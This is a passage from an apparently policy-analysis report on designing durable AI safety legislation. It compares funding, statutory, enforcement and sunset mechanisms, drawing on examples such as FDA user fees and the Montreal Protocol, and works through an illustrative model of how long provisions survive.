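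Cost doesn't fully explain which pledges companies dropped, because Anthropic refused to change its military contract even though refusing was expensive. It is also easy to call a pledge expensive after a company has dropped it. Anthropic's promise to pause cost it nothing in 2023, when its models were far from the most dangerous thresholds, and Google's ban on weapons probably cost it little for years. A pledge that has never cost a company anything hasn't been tested, so we can't infer much from its age about how long it will last.

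Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban on military uses were easy to check, but the companies dropped them anyway. Being easy to check seems to have affected how companies abandoned their pledges more than whether they did. A company that has published a clear restriction has to change the text before openly acting against it, and journalists can compare the two versions. OpenAI could abandon the 20% promise without announcing it, by repeatedly refusing requests for chips, and the public learned about it because former insiders talked to a reporter.

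Anyone who measures durability by reading company websites could easily reach the wrong conclusion. They would find three restrictions withdrawn and might decide that restrictions are the less durable kind of pledge, while missing a research promise that a company broke but left on its website unchanged. With government measures, the error tends to make restrictions look more durable than they are, because an unenforced rule still counts as surviving.

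Like the best-known spending riders, these pledges are a poor sample of restrictions. Dozens of modest restrictions in company policies may have lasted since 2023 without attracting attention.

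## How to write AI safety provisions that last

The best way to protect a provision depends on what is likely to end it. A programme that might lapse because Congress is busy needs a longer authorisation. A programme that nobody would miss needs supporters, since a longer authorisation would only delay its closure. A testing rule that nobody can enforce needs testers, even if the rule is unlikely to be repealed. Legislators have tried to solve all these problems in other fields, with mixed results.

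### Money that avoids the yearly vote

Funding a programme years in advance protects it from delay and neglect much better than from a majority that wants to close it. From the mid-1970s, Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, so that politicians who disliked a broadcast would find it harder to punish the stations. This worked for about half a century. But when Congress turned against the corporation in July 2025, it cancelled two years of advance money, about $1.1 billion, in a single law.

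Regulated firms can also pay for their own regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply to sell new medicines. In return, the agency agreed to meet performance goals (Brossi, Werner and Reynolds, 2026, *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms*). In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, and fees of various kinds supplied about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

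Drug reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber represents businesses that want the user fees to continue, and it compares an average with medians, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

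The fees lapse every five years unless Congress renews them, which it has done six times, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Six renewals are too few to prove much by themselves. The next is due by the end of September 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official doesn't expect the 2026 election results to affect it.

The companies' support is better evidence that the fees will last. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, supports renewal and warns that without it the FDA would lose its authority to collect the fees. Companies can't sell a new drug without the agency's approval, so a well-staffed agency may be worth more to them than the fee.

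An AI testing office won't have this advantage while testing is voluntary, because a developer that can release its model without waiting for the results has little reason to pay for faster tests. Fees would probably work best alongside a rule requiring a test before release, but the office's income would then depend on that restriction staying in force.

An agency may also become too eager to please the companies that fund it. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before a review deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons, though FDA officials disputed their data. At an April 2026 meeting, consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026).

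The drug fees also depend on the annual budget. The yearly spending act sets how much the agency may collect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. The agency can collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a set level. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes this condition as a guardrail that stops fees from replacing taxpayers' money.

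The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft law that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would go further by letting the federal testing centre charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors and spend the money without a yearly vote. The draft also authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. If five developers split that sum equally, each would pay $20 million a year. But the section that creates the centre would expire after three years, and the power to charge fees would expire with it.

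A fixed share of a larger budget is simpler, and has protected ethics research in the US genome programme since the 1990s. Changing the AI testing centre's funding in NIST's budget from "up to $10 million" to "at least $10 million" would guarantee that amount at no extra cost. The main weakness of a fixed share is that it shrinks when the larger budget does. Officials can also relabel other work to count towards it.

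### Tying a restriction to the capacity it needs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first, partly because of the cost. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

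The fund had $240 million for its first three years and has $965 million for 2024 to 2026. In its first three decades it received about $4 billion. It has paid to convert factories and train technicians, and it supports a small government ozone office in most developing countries.

The treaty states that developing countries' ability to meet their targets under the restriction will depend on financial help and access to technology. A country that can't comply because the help didn't arrive can notify the other members, who must then decide what to do. They can't begin proceedings against it in the meantime.

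Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. The most serious known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after authorities there acted.

The Multilateral Fund was not the only reason the Montreal Protocol worked. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and chemical companies had found affordable substitutes. Nobody has an equally good substitute for an AI model whose dangerous abilities are also useful. The funding is also less secure than the restrictions, because donors must agree on a new budget every three years, while the restrictions have no end date.

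An AI law that requires testing by a public institute could handle a loss of funding in two ways. It could suspend the requirement whenever the institute ran out of money, which would be fair to firms but would give opponents of the requirement a reason to push for cuts to the institute's budget. Or it could make firms hire licensed private testers until the institute reopened. Firms that found private testing more expensive would then have a reason to defend the institute.

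### Statutes and duties that outsiders can check

A public body without its own statute can depend on a single contract or a minister's goodwill. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each known software flaw a standard number, so that security teams know they are discussing the same one. In April 2025 its federal contract nearly ran out. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* on a plan to write the federal cybersecurity agency's role in the programme into law.

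Congress can choose among several versions of a statute for the AI testing centre. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would add the centre to NIST's founding act in a section with no end date. The House Science Committee's bill would last five years. Roll Call reported that the committee approved it unanimously, so its sponsors may have had enough support for a longer term. Even a permanent statute wouldn't pay the staff, since Congress can withhold funding without repealing the law, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

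Congress could also turn company pledges, including recent ones, into legal duties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow AI development, and that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

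American law already enforces some voluntary promises. If a company breaks its published privacy policy, the Federal Trade Commission can treat it as having deceived its customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated an earlier privacy settlement with the commission. But a company can avoid such penalties by promising less.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would set a minimum standard. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have to publish an AI safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year. A Commerce Department official would decide what every framework must contain. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue, so a president couldn't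 single-handedly suspend the law the way Trump suspended the TikTok ban.

The minimum matters because the bill lets companies revise their own frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer that makes a significant change to publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, unless the official had required everyone to make such a promise. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to two committees on 23 July.

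Agency regulations can't have a statute's protection, but careful drafting and timing help them last. Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, describes several methods in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025). Agencies published important rules earlier in the president's last year to avoid fast-track repeal under the Congressional Review Act. They also made more use of severability clauses, which say that the rest of a rule should stay in force if a court strikes down one part.

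Early publication slows an ordinary repeal but doesn't prevent it. Severability would be useful in an AI law that combined several kinds of restriction. If a court found that a ban on certain AI-generated text violated free speech, the law's testing duties could remain in force.

### Users who would notice the loss

In 1914 Congress began funding agricultural extension, in which advisers from state universities teach farmers new methods. Farmers in many counties formed farm bureaus to support their adviser, and these later joined to form the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful national lobby. Extension still receives federal money. Critics complained that it served the prosperous farmers who ran the bureaus better than it served poor ones.

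An AI testing institute could win similar support by doing work that particular people need. Hospitals that relied on its results to choose diagnostic software, for example, would quickly notice if the results stopped. The Senate bill would create a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, which NIST's director must consult at least every three months. This is a weaker approach, because a hospital would have much less reason to complain about losing a quarterly meeting than about losing test results it used.

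The institute would also have to avoid extension's problem. If AI developers were its most active users, they might press it to develop the tests they preferred and neglect the ones they feared.

The drafter of a training grant has to decide how widely to spread the money. With $50 million a year, Congress could give ten universities $5 million each, enough for a department to depend on. But then only a few members of Congress would have one of those universities in their district. A requirement that graduates work for a federal agency, like the one in CyberCorps, would also give the agencies a reason to defend the grant.

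### A worked example

Imagine a law with four provisions. It bans the use of AI to design pathogens, requires developers to test advanced models before release, sets up a public institute to check the tests, and funds a grant to train testers. The earlier model of repeal and renewal gives a rough idea of how long each would last, though the rates in the table are invented. In the table, the testing duty has a higher risk of repeal than the ban because a few rich firms would pay for the tests, and the grant has better odds of renewal than the institute because universities would defend it.

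| Provision | Assumption | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 2% chance of repeal each year | 82% |
| Testing duty on firms | 4% chance of repeal each year | 66% |
| Public testing institute | 95% chance of renewal each year | 60% |
| Training grant | 97% chance of renewal each year | 74% |

If these outcomes are independent, there is a 24% chance that all four provisions last ten years and a 27% chance (0.66 × 0.40) that the duty survives but the institute doesn't. The second outcome would leave firms running tests that no public body checks.

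Suppose Congress renews the institute every five years instead of every year, with the same 95% chance at each vote. Over ten years, the institute faces two votes instead of ten, so its chance of survival rises from about 60% to 90% (0.95^2). The chance that the duty survives without the institute falls from 27% to about 6%. The longer term makes the restriction much more likely to work, although the restriction itself is no harder to repeal.

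This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the institute | Yearly votes | Five-yearly votes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance at every vote | 60% | 90% |
| 99% chance at every vote | 90% | 98% |
| 95% at yearly votes, 77% at five-yearly votes | 60% | 59% |
| 95% at every vote, and a 2% chance of cancellation in each year without one | 60% | 77% |

The 99% row is closest to the record of the US assistance programmes that Berry, Burden and Howell studied. If an AI institute were equally safe, the longer term would add only eight percentage points. The 77% row is the pessimistic case, because a vote held once every five years gives opponents more to gain and more time to prepare. If that cut the odds to 77%, the longer term would have no advantage.

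The outcomes probably aren't independent either. A Congress that wanted to help AI developers might repeal the testing duty and close the institute in the same year. If the two tended to end together, the chance of having the duty without the institute would be below 27%, perhaps as low as 7%.

In the model with yearly votes, suspending the duty whenever the institute lost its money would cut the duty's chance of being in force after ten years from 66% to 40%. If firms had to use private testers instead, the chance would stay at 66%. A drafter who cares most about keeping the restriction should therefore prefer private testers as a backup, as long as they are competent and independent.

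A provision can survive and still become less useful. If the cost of testing an advanced model rose by half every year, an annual budget fixed for five years would pay for about a fifth as many tests in the last year as in the first (1 ÷ 1.5^4). A five-year budget for AI testing would need to grow automatically, or Congress would need to be able to add money between renewals.

### When a lasting rule does harm

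Making a rule hard to remove is harmful if the rule is wrong. Suppose Congress banned the release of any AI model that could find serious flaws in software. At first the ban might slow down attackers. But if attackers abroad had equally good models two years later, the ban would mainly stop American hospitals and banks from finding the flaws before the attackers did.

Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this objection in 1789. He thought every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. James Madison replied that people's rights would become insecure whenever the laws behind them were about to expire. Both arguments are stronger for AI, because legislators in 2036 will understand it far better than those of 2026, but a company deciding whether to build a $50 million testing laboratory wants to know that the testing rule will last.

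Fees, set-asides and loyal users make the problem worse, because they also protect programmes that have stopped being useful. A testing institute with guaranteed income could keep running tests that no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

Computing thresholds are the clearest case of a rule that ages badly, since a fixed number can end up missing dangerous models or covering harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official change its threshold of 10^26 calculations, but only upwards. The official must consider improvements in efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower it. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year. By the first review, after two years, a developer could match a model that had just met the original threshold with about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations, and the official would have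 no power to bring that developer under the law.

### Sunset clauses, reviews and delegated updating

Legislators can keep a rule up to date by making it expire, by ordering regular reviews, or by letting an official change the details.

| Method | Who must act to keep the rule current | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | The reviewer, then the legislature | The old rule continues |
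| Delegated updating | An official | The old rule continues |

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defends temporary laws as a way to deal with new and poorly understood risks, because they let legislators act early and correct mistakes later. Rebecca Kysar, also a legal scholar, criticises them because each expiry date gives legislators another chance to extract donations from groups that want an extension.

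Time allowed for compliance can shorten an already short term. In Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the main duties on developers would end after three years, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their first safety frameworks, so those frameworks would be compulsory for only about two years. The same draft would extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

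A law can also set expiry dates for individual decisions instead of for the power to make them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop the development or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. A mistaken order would expire on its own, and the secretary would still have the power to act in the next emergency.

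Reviews appeal to supporters of a restriction mainly because the rule stays in force while people reconsider it. But agencies have missed many review deadlines, and some legislatures ignore the results. Reviews under the Montreal Protocol have one of the best records. Expert panels must assess the science at least every four years, and members have repeatedly sped up the timetable for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals in response. Most treaty changes bind only the countries that ratify them, but a faster timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers binds every member.

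Delegated updates are usually faster because they don't need a new law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the computing threshold for the Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models, currently 10^25 calculations. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months. The Commission holds this power for five-year terms, which renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

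Delegation lets an official who dislikes a rule weaken it without a vote. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies claim broad powers that a statute doesn't clearly give them, as Revesz describes. A US law should therefore state exactly which numbers an official may change and by how much. A lower limit on the threshold would protect small developers, and an upper limit would stop a hostile official from exempting everyone.

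The law should also specify what happens if the official misses a review. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but its section on thresholds sets no penalty for missing one, so the old thresholds would remain. Someone harmed by the delay could ask a court to order the review, but the people at risk from an untested model might struggle to prove that the delay had harmed them.

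Congress has used a stronger default to close military bases. In most of the five rounds between 1988 and 2005, an independent commission proposed a list of bases to close. Once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days, which it never did.

The law in the worked example could treat a missed review in a similar way. A government panel would propose a new threshold every two years. If the responsible official didn't accept or replace it within 90 days, the panel's figure would take effect unless Congress passed a law blocking it. The main weakness is that a president could leave the panel without members, as Trump did with the National Science Board. To guard against this, the law could let existing members stay until their successors arrive and bar the president from dismissing them without good cause, although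 the Supreme Court has become increasingly sceptical of such limits.
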